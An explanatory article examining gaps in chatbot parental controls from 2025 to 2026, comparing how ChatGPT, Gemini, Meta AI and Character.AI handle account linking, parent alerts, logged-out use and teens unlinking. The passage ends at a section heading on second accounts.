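# Gaps in chatbot parental controls: logged-out use, unlinking and second accounts

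## What do chatbot parental controls do, and what are they attached to?

Chatbot parental controls are settings that let a parent limit a child's use of the service or switch off some of its features. A parent might block the chatbot at night, turn off its voice mode, or receive a message when the child appears to be in danger. The makers of the main consumer chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Meta AI) and the role-play service Character.AI, introduced most of these settings in 2025 and 2026.

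Nearly all chatbot parental controls act on an account. A parent who sets up ChatGPT's controls gains some control over the teenager's ChatGPT account, but not over accounts with other companies, and only while the parent's and teenager's accounts stay linked. Limits set on a phone, computer or home network do not depend on which chatbot account the teenager uses.

Lawsuits pushed the companies to add parental controls sooner. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to his death, and OpenAI released its parental controls the following month. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, tied the release to the suit. OpenAI did not mention the case in its launch post, though it named the attorneys general of California and Delaware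 among the people it had worked with. Parents of teenagers had also sued Character.AI at least twice by March 2025.

### The products, from March 2025 to December 2026

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, acted first, launching a weekly email for parents on 25 March 2025. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) reports that the email lists the teen's average daily time on the platform, the characters the teen talked to most and the time spent with each, but not the text of the chats. Parents get the report only if the teen chooses to share it.

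Seven months later, on 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, with a shrinking daily time limit until then and a new system for checking ages, as Fortune (2025) reported. The parental report remained available after those chats ended, and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, still listed it in May 2026. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and kept the service running while it looked for a buyer, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A bidder won the platform at auction in early December, subject to court approval. When it announced the result, Character.AI said that the accounts and data of under-18s will not go to the buyer.

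Google began with children under 13. On 28 April 2025 it emailed parents that these children would soon be able to use Gemini if a parent supervised their Google account through Family Link, Google's app for managing a child's account. 9to5Google's *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link* (2025) reported the plan the same day. Gemini stays off for these children until a parent turns it on. As of July 2026, Google emails the parent when the child first activates the app and lets the parent turn it off again at any time. Google does not offer Gemini on supervised accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

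OpenAI released parental controls to all ChatGPT users on 29 September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a link between a parent's account and a teen's, a handful of settings the parent manages, and an alert when trained reviewers see signs that the teen may be in acute distress. The company has since added features. In July 2026, for example, it gave linked parents a setting for study mode (in which ChatGPT guides a student through a problem instead of giving the answer) and began notifying them when it deactivates a teen's account over violent threats (OpenAI, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026).

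Meta announced its controls before it had built them. Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 17 October 2025) promised that parents would be able to switch off a teen's one-to-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see the topics a teen discusses with AI. In January 2026, before releasing the controls, Meta paused all teen access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version of the characters. The topic summaries came in April, according to Social Media Today's *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*. As of June 2026, teens could still talk only to Meta's general assistant, so the two promised controls on characters had nothing to block.

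In July 2026, Meta began alerting supervising parents when a teen's chats suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. Software flags the chats, and a person reviews each one before Meta alerts the parent, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). The alerts started in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and are due in the rest of the world by the end of the year. When parents choose Instagram's stricter content setting, Meta AI now becomes more restrictive too.

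OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, a version of ChatGPT with extra protections and study tools, on 18 August 2026. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company will place users in this version automatically, without any action by a parent, if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its own system estimates that they are under 18.

### Three layers of protection

Each of these products combines protections that depend on different facts about the user. For example, if a 15-year-old writes to Meta AI about suicide, it offers support and crisis resources, as it would for an adult, according to Nield's *I Analyzed the Seven Biggest AI Chatbots* (Lifehacker, November 2026). If the same teenager asks for a romantic role-play, Meta AI is designed to decline because Meta classifies the account as a minor's. A parent receives an alert about the suicide conversation only if the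 family has set up supervision.

ChatGPT's protections are divided in the same way. The safeguards that apply to every user come from OpenAI's usage policies and its general instructions to the model. A side-by-side comparison in OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* summarises the adult version as balancing safety, helpfulness and the user's autonomy, and avoiding behaviour that could contribute to risk, harm or illegal activity.

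Teen protections depend on age. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the material that ChatGPT handles with extra care on a minor's account:

- graphic violence and gore
- viral challenges that could push risky behaviour
- sexual, romantic or violent role-play
- content that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming

OpenAI also shows no advertisements on these accounts, sends reminders to take a break, and instructs the model not to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. All of this requires OpenAI to have the user's correct age. It relies on the age the user gave, a verified age, or age prediction, which estimates age from signals such as the topics a person raises and the times of day they use the account.

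The remaining layer exists only on a linked account. It consists of the settings a parent manages and the safety notifications OpenAI sends to that parent.

The division between these last two layers has changed. When the controls launched in September 2025, a teen's account received the additional content protections once a parent linked to it, and OpenAI called parental controls the most effective way, for the time being, to get a teenager into the age-appropriate version. By 20 January 2026, when OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) appeared, anyone who gave an age under 18 at sign-up received extra safeguards automatically, and OpenAI had begun to estimate other users' ages. A test of an unlinked teen account from autumn 2025 therefore examined weaker default protections than a teenager gets now, at least by OpenAI's description.

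In its help pages of 22 November 2026, OpenAI still describes linking as adding safeguards against graphic content, viral challenges, role-play and extreme beauty ideals, which is almost word for word its list of teen protections. For a teenager whom OpenAI has already identified as a minor, linking appears to add little filtering. A linked parent may even be able to reduce filtering by turning off the sensitive-content safeguard, although the account then keeps its other teen protections.

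### How linking works in ChatGPT

Either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link their ChatGPT accounts. To invite a teenager, a parent opens the parental controls page in ChatGPT's settings, adds a family member and enters the teenager's phone number or email address. The teenager receives a text or an email with a link and accepts. The parent has no control over the teenager's account until the invited person accepts.

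The invitation is tied to the personal ChatGPT account registered to that address or number, and the link covers only that account. According to the 22 November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent can link with several teens, but each teen can link with only one parent or guardian. In a family with two households, only one parent therefore gets the settings and alerts. Linking is also optional. Nield notes that under-18s need a parent's consent to open a ChatGPT account, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, as of 3 December 2026, describes linking as something families may add.

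Once the accounts are linked, the parent selects the teen's name and sees a page of settings. The teen can see them too but cannot change the ones that the parent manages. There were six at the launch in September 2025. A year later Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* went through ten, and by 22 November 2026 there were eleven:

| Setting | What it governs | Default |
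|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Extra filtering of sensitive or age-inappropriate material | On |
| Improve the model for everyone | Use of the teen's conversations to improve OpenAI's models | On |
| Reference saved memories | Personalised answers based on what ChatGPT has stored about the teen | On in most regions |
| Health | Access to the health feature and connected health data | On where available |
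| Codex network access | Internet connections by code that ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's productivity agent, runs | On |
| Cloud browser | Visits to public websites by ChatGPT Work | On |
| Voice mode | Spoken conversation | On |
| Image generation | Creating and editing images | On |
| Study mode | Whether new chats start in study mode | Off |
| Study hours | A schedule for starting new chats in study mode | Off |
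| Quiet hours | Times when the teen cannot use ChatGPT | Off |

By default, linking the accounts sets no time limit and turns off no features, and OpenAI may use the teenager's conversations to improve its models. A parent who links the accounts but changes no settings mostly gains the alerts.

People disagree about whether the defaults should lean this way. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that memory is among ChatGPT's most "attachment-driving" features, because a chatbot that remembers less about a user is less likely to form a relationship with them. Engadget's guide therefore advises parents to turn memory off, but it recommends leaving voice and images on for accessibility and for making infographics.

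Several settings do less than their names suggest. Study hours changes how eligible new chats begin but doesn't block anything; only quiet hours stops the teenager from using ChatGPT. Turning off Health disconnects the feature and deletes the synced data, but the teenager can still ask ChatGPT ordinary health questions. Turning off Codex network access and the cloud browser doesn't affect ChatGPT's search function. Some changes apply only to new conversations, so an old chat may continue under the old settings.

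Safety notifications are on by default when the accounts link, though a few hours may pass before OpenAI can send any. As of 22 November 2026 a parent may hear from the company in these cases:

- Trained reviewers identify a serious concern about self-harm.
- Trained reviewers identify behaviour that may point to disordered eating.
- OpenAI permanently closes the account over conversations about acts of violence.
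- ChatGPT ends a conversation, or temporarily suspends the account, over a serious concern about violence or harm to others. OpenAI was still rolling this one out.

Parents receive the alert by email, text or push notification, depending on their settings. OpenAI's head of youth and families, Lauren Jonas, told Engadget that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt. But the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, reported that testers received no alerts when they discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts.

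Either the parent or the teen can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teen does, the parent gets a notice and loses the settings and alerts for that account. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older. OpenAI then notifies both people and removes the teen protections.

### What a parent cannot see

A linked parent cannot read a teenager's conversations, browse the chat history or watch activity as it happens. An alert may contain a short description of the type of concern, any action OpenAI took on the account, and support resources, but it does not include a transcript. OpenAI's support staff will not supply one on request. OpenAI also does not describe any regular report on the topics a teen raises or the time a teen spends.

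Other companies show parents different information. Character.AI's email reports how much time a teen spends on the service and which characters they talk to. Meta shows supervising parents up to ten topics from the past seven days, but not the messages or replies, and the teen can see the same list. The topics are broad. As of June 2026, Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* lists physical health, emotional health, healthcare and substance use under "Health and Well-being", so a question about a sprained ankle and a question about drugs could produce the same entry. Meta presents the list as a way to start a conversation, and categories this broad can do little more than that.

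There are decent reasons for not showing parents the text of conversations. A teenager who expects a parent to read everything may stop asking a chatbot about the things that matter, or may ask somewhere else. But without the text, a parent can't easily tell what a month without an alert from ChatGPT means. The teenager may be well, the system may have missed something, or the conversation may have taken place outside the linked account.

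### Which layers remain in which situation

A teen can unlink their account or use ChatGPT without signing in. OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* describes signed-out use, as of 2 December 2026, as available in supported countries, with one conversation at a time and no saved history. Nield reports that OpenAI applies its under-18 limits to everyone who uses ChatGPT this way. By contrast, Google's added Gemini filters for minors cover those who have signed in.

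A second ChatGPT account with an adult age isn't linked to the parent, and it gets teen protections only if age prediction identifies the user as a teen. ChatGPT's controls also don't affect other companies' apps, whose own rules vary widely. Nield found that Microsoft lets parents set hours for Copilot and disable some of its features, while Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has a children's mode that is easy to bypass.

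The table shows how things stand for a teenager whose usual chatbot is ChatGPT, as of early December 2026.

| Situation | Safeguards for every user | Teen protections | Linked settings and alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unlinked account | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logged out | Yes | Reportedly | No |
| Second account, adult age | Yes | If predicted | No |
| Another company's app | Its own | Its own | No |

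## What protection is left when a teen uses a chatbot without logging in?

A parent's ChatGPT settings don't apply when a teenager opens ChatGPT in a browser without signing in, because OpenAI attaches those settings to the teenager's account. The safeguards that cover every user still apply. OpenAI also reportedly applies its content limits for minors to all anonymous visitors. If so, logging out removes less protection than it did in 2025, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether those limits apply.

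### What the parent loses

Quiet hours and study hours don't apply when a teen is signed out. A parent may have blocked the linked account from 10 p.m. on school nights, but signed-out visitors can still use ChatGPT's home page at any hour.

Losing the feature switches matters less, because logged-out ChatGPT has fewer features to switch off. Zenken's *ChatGPT Without Logging In*, a company guide from 2026, lists image generation, file uploads and the advanced voice mode as features that need an account, so a parent who has turned off images loses little when the teen logs out. But a parent's choice to keep a linked teen's conversations out of model training no longer applies once the teen logs out. Logged-out use has its own training setting, which OpenAI saves in the browser, so someone has to check it again on each new browser or device, and after clearing the browser's data.

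Losing the alerts to parents is more serious. If a teenager writes about suicide while signed out, ChatGPT may still offer a crisis line, but OpenAI has no linked parent to contact. Its alerts about violence follow the suspension or closure of an account, and in signed-out use there is no account to suspend or close.

The parent also doesn't learn that the teen has signed out. OpenAI tells a parent when a teen unlinks, but it describes no notice for signing out. Such a notice would be odd, since people sign out of accounts all the time. The accounts stay linked, and the parent's settings page looks the same as before.

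Age prediction also has little information about signed-out visitors. OpenAI describes it as drawing on signals linked to an account, including how long the account has existed and how and when the person uses it, and a signed-out visitor has no such history. A teen may hint at their age by mentioning tenth-grade homework, but OpenAI does not describe any system for estimating the ages of people without accounts.

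Logged-out ChatGPT also lacks saved memory and stored chats. Starting a new chat discards the previous one, and the current chat is available only in the same browser until the session ends. After that, neither the teenager nor a parent can retrieve it. If the teenager creates an account, OpenAI carries over only the latest conversation.

Children's advocates disagree about whether a chatbot is safer without memory. Josh Golin of Fairplay wants memory off because it encourages attachment. Robbie Torney, who runs AI programs at the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, argues in Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls* that memory may help ChatGPT notice distress that builds over several conversations. Logged-out use removes both the attachment risk and the chance of detection. A teenager who treats ChatGPT as a confidant would probably find logged-out use a poor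 substitute, since each conversation starts from nothing, but it works well for a homework answer or a single frightening question late at night.

The one-chat limit may also encourage teenagers to keep a single conversation going so that ChatGPT remembers what they said. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

### Does OpenAI treat anonymous visitors as minors?

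OpenAI first let people use ChatGPT without an account in April 2024. OpenAI's *Start Using ChatGPT Instantly* announced extra content safeguards for these users, including blocks on a wider range of categories, but did not list them. Anonymous users therefore had stricter filtering than account holders well before ChatGPT had a teen version. Access without an account was initially unavailable in most of Europe. As of 2 December 2026, it is available in Europe and the UK, though some visitors may still have to log in, depending on their location or network.

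When OpenAI released its parental controls in autumn 2025, Consumer Reports warned that children could bypass the safeguards by using ChatGPT without logging in, opening a new account or wording their prompts creatively. Internet Matters' guide for parents, *ChatGPT parental controls*, also warns that children who don't log in can "avoid any controls you have set". The guide is undated, but it explains study hours, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026, so Internet Matters was still giving this warning almost a year after the controls came out.

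The main reply to these warnings comes from Nield, who reported in November 2026 that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT applies its default under-18 limits to people who use it anonymously. If so, a teenager who signs out still gets the more cautious answers that ChatGPT gives on a minor's account.

This is hard to trace to a statement by OpenAI, and Nield gives no date for it. OpenAI's help page on logged-out use does not mention minors, and its pages on age prediction, parental controls and ChatGPT for Teens describe the limits as applying to accounts. OpenAI's public statements are more general. In a September 2025 post quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT could ask to see your ID*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that ChatGPT would treat people as minors whenever their age was in doubt. OpenAI repeated the principle in January 2026, promising a safer default when it is unsure of someone's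 age or has incomplete information.

OpenAI has very little information about an anonymous visitor, so the rule that Nield reports would follow naturally from the general principle. But Altman and OpenAI were both explaining age prediction, which OpenAI built for accounts, and an inference from a general principle is weaker evidence than a published rule.

Another reason for caution is that Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published the day ChatGPT for Teens launched, listed OpenAI's ability to detect logged-out teens among the open questions. If every logged-out visitor already had the teen limits, OpenAI would not have needed to detect which ones were teens. Perhaps the default came later, or OpenAI had not explained it clearly. Torney was well placed to know, because Common Sense Media had advised OpenAI on the original parental controls.

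It is also unclear whether the default "under-18 limits" include only the content filter or everything in the teen version. OpenAI describes break reminders, homework reminders and study hours as features for eligible teen accounts, and its instructions for getting started begin with signing in. Torney and Radesky ask how easily a frustrated student could get the answer from a logged-out session after ChatGPT for Teens has offered step-by-step help. In such a session, ChatGPT could well refuse a violent role-play but still complete algebra homework.

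Internet Matters' 2025 warning about the controls a parent has set still holds, because signing out still avoids the schedule, the switches and the alerts. Consumer Reports' warning that year covered the safeguards more broadly, and that part may be out of date. In autumn 2025 the extra content filter still came with linking, so a teenager who signed out lost it along with the parent's settings. If Nield's report is correct, the filter now stays on after the teenager signs out.

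Even then, OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* says the filter makes certain responses less likely but does not guarantee that every answer will be appropriate.

### Other companies' chatbots

Google takes a different approach with Gemini. In April 2024, according to the technology site Tech.co, Gemini still required an account. By November 2026 anyone could start a chat in a browser with no checks, and Nield found that only Gemini's general restrictions protect these conversations. Those restrictions are meant to steer people away from self-harm, suicide, violence and illegal activity, and to offer crisis support. A signed-out teenager misses the additional protections for minors, which:

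- prevent Gemini from taking on a persona
- guard against emotional dependence
- discourage bullying
- limit conversations about alcohol, vaping and eating disorders

Signed-out visitors reach Gemini's usage limits fairly quickly, which may cut a long conversation short. Under Google's rules, children under 13 are supposed to have Gemini only if a parent turns it on, but they can open the signed-out version in a browser without that permission unless something on the device or network blocks it.

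Apple requires an account to use Siri AI, so teens can't use it logged out. Signing in doesn't give them much extra protection, though, because its safeguards are essentially the same for teens and adults, according to Nield. Anthropic allows only adults to register for Claude, so there is no teen version to lose by logging out. Tech.co also listed Claude as requiring an account in April 2024.

Nield reports no rule from Microsoft or Meta for people who use Copilot or Meta AI without signing in. Microsoft promises age-appropriate responses, without personalised results or advertisements, to users it has identified as under 18. Meta restricts what its AI discusses with teen accounts, including alcohol and substance misuse. Both sets of protections require the company to know that the user is a minor. Copilot would still respond to a logged-out teen's prompts about suicide or drugs with support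 options instead of answers, because it does so for users of all ages.

A teenager loses little protection by using Grok without logging in. A Common Sense Media report that Nield cites found Grok's age checks ineffective, so a signed-in teenager has much the same access as an adult.

Among the companies that accept teenage users, OpenAI is therefore the only one that Nield credits with treating anonymous visitors as minors.

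### How common is it, and has anyone tested it?

There is no public figure for how many teenagers use chatbots without logging in. The nearest evidence is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. It reports that logged-out users made up "a minority share" of ChatGPT users over its sample period, from May 2024 to mid-2025, which could mean 2% or 40%. This is also a share of users rather than messages, and each user may send very few.

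The study doesn't show what teenagers do while logged out. Chatterji and colleagues excluded logged-out users from the messages they classified, partly because their dataset held no logged-out messages from before March 2025. They also excluded anyone who gave an age under 18. Self-reported ages would not have helped much anyway, because logged-out visitors have no account to record an age on.

Tests of the product have also concentrated on accounts. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts between July and September 2026. It used accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17 and, in some further tests, to 19-year-olds, and it describes no logged-out sessions. *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, by the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), an advocacy group, also used a simulated teen account.

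This gap is surprising because the test would take little effort. Researchers could enter the same prompts into ChatGPT signed out, on a teen account and on an adult account, then compare the answers. If the reported default works, the signed-out answers should resemble those on the teen account.

### What the default costs, and what it can't do

Treating every anonymous visitor as a minor means OpenAI doesn't have to guess anyone's age. A system that estimates ages will mistake some teenagers for adults, and a limit that applies to everyone avoids that error. California law gives companies a similar option of protecting all users as children.

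These protections can inconvenience adults. A novelist who wants help with a gruesome scene may get a more cautious answer until they sign in. Even then, age prediction can mistakenly place an adult in the teen version. To leave it, the adult must verify their age with Persona, an outside company that may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI does not receive them. Someone who chose to use ChatGPT anonymously may still not want to show an ID to anyone.

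The restriction should make little difference to most questions, since it covers a fairly narrow range of content. It seems a reasonable way to keep sexual role-play away from a 14-year-old who hasn't logged in. But the default also gives teenagers who want less restricted answers a reason to register with an adult age. They would then be under weaker limits than an anonymous visitor, unless OpenAI's age prediction identifies them as minors.

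Content limits cannot replace alerts to parents. To send an alert, OpenAI would need to know who the teenager is and whom to contact, and collecting that information would end anonymous use for everybody. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests also suggest that alerts depend on weeks of account history, which signed-out visitors don't have. Parents who worry mainly about explicit or violent role-play have some reason to be less concerned about logged-out ChatGPT than in 2025. That doesn't extend to parents who rely on OpenAI to report a crisis, because a teenager can have the whole conversation signed out while the linked account shows nothing unusual.

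## What changes when a teen unlinks, or never links at all?

Unlike signing out, unlinking disconnects the teen's ChatGPT account from the parent's, and OpenAI notifies the parent. The parent loses the parental control settings and safety notifications, but the content limits for minors should stay on.

Far more teenagers probably lack a parent's settings and alerts simply because nobody in the family ever linked the accounts.

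### What unlinking undoes in ChatGPT

A parent and teen must both agree to link their accounts, but either can end the link alone. As of late October 2026, OpenAI describes no waiting period or approval step for unlinking. To restore the link, the parent can only send a new invitation, which the teen can ignore.

OpenAI explains in detail how unlinking affects one setting, Health. If a parent has turned Health off, unlinking removes that block, so the teen can use the feature again if otherwise eligible. The teen has to reconnect each data source, because ChatGPT doesn't automatically restore what it deleted.

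OpenAI doesn't say what happens to the other ten settings. Teens can't change them while the accounts are linked, which implies they can afterwards. Quiet hours presumably stop too, since OpenAI says a parent's schedules no longer apply when the link ends at 18. It is less clear whether a feature the parent switched off, such as image generation, goes back to its default or stays off until the teen turns it on.

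A teen who unlinks or never links should still have the teen protections if OpenAI knows their age. When ChatGPT for Teens came out in August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* described family linking as working alongside protections that belong to the teen account itself.

The main loss is the alerts, as when a teen signs out. Adults can use a separate feature, Trusted Contact, to name one person whom OpenAI may notify about a serious suicide concern. OpenAI doesn't offer it to minors, so a 16-year-old who would accept an alert to an aunt but not to a parent can't set that up.

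### When OpenAI decides that the user is 18

The link and the teen protections also end automatically when OpenAI identifies the account holder as 18 or older. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, as of about late August 2026, the company notifies the account holder about a week ahead and sends a reminder on or shortly before the date. It also notifies a linked parent. OpenAI was still phasing in these automatic changes.

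A user who has just become an adult and wants some of this back can accept another invitation from the parent. They can also turn on the sensitive-content filter, but that restores only some of the teen protections.

The bigger problem is OpenAI mistaking a teen for an adult. A 16-year-old who unlinks keeps the teen protections, but one mistaken for an adult loses them, along with the parent's settings and alerts. The parent gets a warning but can't correct the error, because only the teen can verify their age. OpenAI advises the parent to talk with the teen about verifying. That should work if the teen wants to keep the protections, but a teen who prefers the adult version has little reason to verify. Even if the teen later verifies their age, the parent may have to link the accounts again.

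### Exit rules at other companies

Google is the only company in this comparison that clearly stops a teenager from leaving without a parent's approval.

| Service | Who can end the link before the teen is 18 | Whom the company tells | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT parental controls | Parent or teen | The parent, if the teen ends it | October 2026 |
| Google Family Link | Parent, or teen with the parent's approval | Both | March 2026 |
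| Meta supervision | Parent or teen | The other person | About January 2026 |
| Character.AI parental reports | Parent or teen, though accounts conflict on whether the parent must confirm | The parent, if the teen ends it | August 2026 |

Until Google adopted its rule in January 2026, a child could end Family Link supervision alone at 13, or at whatever age their country lets children manage a Google account. Google emailed children shortly before they reached that age to tell them so. *Google Backtracks on Teen Parental Controls After Public Backlash* (Constantinescu, 2026) describes the alarm this caused among parents and child safety advocates.

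Google then changed the rule worldwide. Kate Charlet, its head of global privacy, safety and security, said protections would stay in place "until both the parent and teen feel ready for the next step". Her comment appears in Creative Collaboration's *Google changes key parental control setting in wake of high-profile criticism* (2026), a repost of a Mashable report.

Under the new rule, Google still emails both the parent and the child when the child turns 13. If the child does nothing, the existing supervision continues. The child can instead move to a version for teenagers, but until age 18 needs a parent's approval to end supervision altogether.

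In May 2026, one Google help page still described the old rule, under which a teen could leave supervision on their own, and Google would then notify the parent and temporarily lock the teen's supervised Android devices. That page was probably out of date, since Google had announced the change for every country.

Google requires a teen's consent before a parent can supervise an account the teen already has. But a teen who agrees at 14 can't withdraw alone for four years.

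Meta's rule is closer to OpenAI's, but with a short delay. According to Meta's *Remove supervision*, a teen who ends supervision has 24 hours to undo the decision and can't set up supervision with another parent until that time has passed. The delay at least prevents a teen from immediately switching supervision from a strict parent to a lenient one.

Accounts of Character.AI's rule differ on whether a teen needs a parent's confirmation to unlink. When the parental reports launched in March 2025, THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reported that a teen could ask to stop them but the parent had to confirm. A copy of the company's Safety Center published in May 2026 by ConductAtlas, a policy-tracking site, has the same rule. But according to a copy of Character.AI's help text from k-ID, the company that handles the parent connection,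 either side can disconnect at any time and the parent gets a notice. That copy is undated but was online in August 2026.

The company may have changed the rule when it moved the reports to k-ID's system. By then the reports also covered less, because k-ID lists only the teen's screen time and no longer the characters they talk to most. A parent who stops getting screen-time figures loses much less than one who misses a crisis alert.

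### Should a teenager be able to end the link?

Many parents want more control than an optional link gives them. *How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 1,511 American public school parents, commissioned by the National Parents Union, an advocacy group. Of these parents, 79% wanted chatbots to require a parent's permission before a minor could use them, and 85% wanted an alert if their child discussed anything harmful or illegal. The published results don't cover unlinking, but parents who want that alert probably don't want their child to be able to turn it off.

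Safe on Social, an online-safety education company, argues in *What ChatGPT for Teens Should Teach Us This Digital Citizenship Week* (2026) that alerts work only if a parent links the accounts. It says a child's safety therefore depends on the parent having the time, the technical confidence and "a willing teenager".

The main argument for letting teenagers unlink is privacy. Joshua Goodman, a psychologist at Southern Oregon University, says in CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* that teens who aren't comfortable discussing their sexuality with their parents may find it easier to ask a chatbot about sexual health. He doesn't think this is necessarily bad. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Convenience Drives Teen Generative AI Use* (2025), a survey of 1,000 American users of generative AI aged 15 to 18, found that LGBTQ+ teens were more likely than others to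 talk to chatbots about their feelings and tended to worry more about privacy.

Some people hold parts of both positions. In *Character.AI's New Parental Controls Are Comically Easy for Kids to Bypass*, Harrison Dupré criticised Character.AI in March 2025 for letting teenagers decide whether to turn the controls on. She also warned that it could be destructive or even dangerous for parents to watch a teen's intimate conversations with a chatbot.

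ChatGPT's link exposes much less than that, since the parent never sees the conversations, but an alert still tells the parent what kind of concern OpenAI has found. Even that could make things worse for a teenager who is afraid of a parent or whose distress is about a parent. OpenAI can't easily tell such a home from a safe one, and if unlinking required the parent's approval, the person the teenager fears would make the decision.

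Teenagers may also be more willing to link their accounts if they can end the link themselves than if it lasts until they turn 18, though no study appears to have compared the two. Vaishnavi J, who advises companies on youth safety, asked in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025) how to build such measures so that they feel supportive to teens and don't alienate them.

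In the Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026), a survey of 1,003 American chatbot users aged 13 to 17, 84% said they would be okay with a parent checking their chat history, and 81% said warnings to parents about concerning questions would be helpful. Agreeing to oversight is easier in a survey than in practice. But if the answers are roughly right, a ban on unlinking would change little for most teens and would mainly affect the minority who object, some of them for good reasons.

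A ban on unlinking would also achieve less on ChatGPT than it does in Family Link. Google's supervision covers a whole Google account and can extend to the phone, so a teen who can't leave it remains restricted. A teen who couldn't unlink their ChatGPT account could still use ChatGPT signed out, and the parent wouldn't be notified. For chatbots, letting teens unlink and notifying the parent therefore seems better than blocking it, whether or not the notice discourages anyone.

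That conclusion is easier to accept for a 17-year-old than for a 13-year-old. OpenAI and Meta apply the same exit rule at both ages, and Google has the opposite rule but also applies it at both ages. A rule that loosened with age would fit the argument about autonomy better.

### Families that never link

Unlinking can affect only families that have linked accounts. If, for illustration, 10% of teenage users had a linked parent and a fifth of those teens later unlinked, unlinking would remove 2% of teenage users from parental controls, while 90% would never have been under them. Families that never link also get no unlink notice, so nothing from the company prompts a parent to ask questions.

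There is no published figure for how many families use parental controls on chatbots, so the best substitutes are surveys about devices. In the Family Online Safety Institute's early 2025 survey of 1,000 American parents, as reported by the parenting site MadeForMums, 51% used parental controls on their child's tablet, 47% on a smartphone, 43% on a laptop and 35% on a games console.

The share was much the same a year later. The Family Online Safety Institute's *New Fosi Research* (2026) covered families in the United States and Australia in spring 2026. Among those with access to a smartphone, 49% had parental controls on it, while 68% had at least one household rule about its use. Depending on the type of control, 81% to 86% of parents and children who used them said they worked.

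Linking a chatbot account probably appeals to fewer families because it takes more steps. The parent has to know that the teen uses that chatbot, open an account with the same company, send or receive an invitation, and get the teen to agree. A family that uses three chatbots would have to repeat this for each one that offers linking.

The first step for parents is knowing that their teen uses chatbots, and many don't know. In Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (2026), based on a survey from autumn 2025, 64% of American teens said they used chatbots but only 51% of parents said their teen did. About three in ten parents weren't sure. Even if every parent who answered yes was right, about a fifth of the teenagers who used chatbots had a parent who didn't know it.

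The next step is for the parent and teen to talk, but roughly four in ten parents in Pew's survey had never talked to their teen about chatbots. In households earning under $30,000 a year, 43% of parents had had that conversation, compared with 56% in higher-income households. If linking follows the same pattern, the alerts will reach poorer families less often.

Later surveys differ on how much families talk about AI safety. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, and more than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about it. In the Family Online Safety Institute's survey from the summer of 2026, 90% of parents said they had discussed chatbot safety with their teen in the past year, and 85% of teens agreed. That survey covered only teens who use chatbots and parents of such teens, so it left out younger children and probably most parents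 who don't know their teen uses chatbots. Talking doesn't necessarily lead to limits. In the institute's 2025 survey of older teens, 57% said their parents had no rules about generative AI.

Social networks had low uptake of parental controls earlier. In January 2024 Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a US Senate committee that about 200,000 parents used Snapchat's parental tools, when the app had around 20 million teenage users in the United States. Those tools also required the teen to accept an invitation. The figures are almost three years old, and uptake may be higher for chatbots, especially after the publicity around the lawsuits.

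None of the four companies compared here appears to have published its number of linked accounts. OpenAI could have done so in October 2026, when it released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* gives the average daily time and reports that under 2% of teens chat for more than three hours at a stretch. Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) adds that almost 1.2 million teens used ChatGPT's interactive maths and science visualisations in a single week, and more than 180,000 used study mode. Neither article gives the number of teens with a linked parent.

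OpenAI must already know how many parent and teen accounts are linked, because it can't send an alert without knowing which parent's account is linked to which teen's. Publishing that number every few months, along with the number of links that teenagers end, would show how many families the settings and alerts cover and how many leave.

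## Can a second account or a false age put a teen outside the controls?

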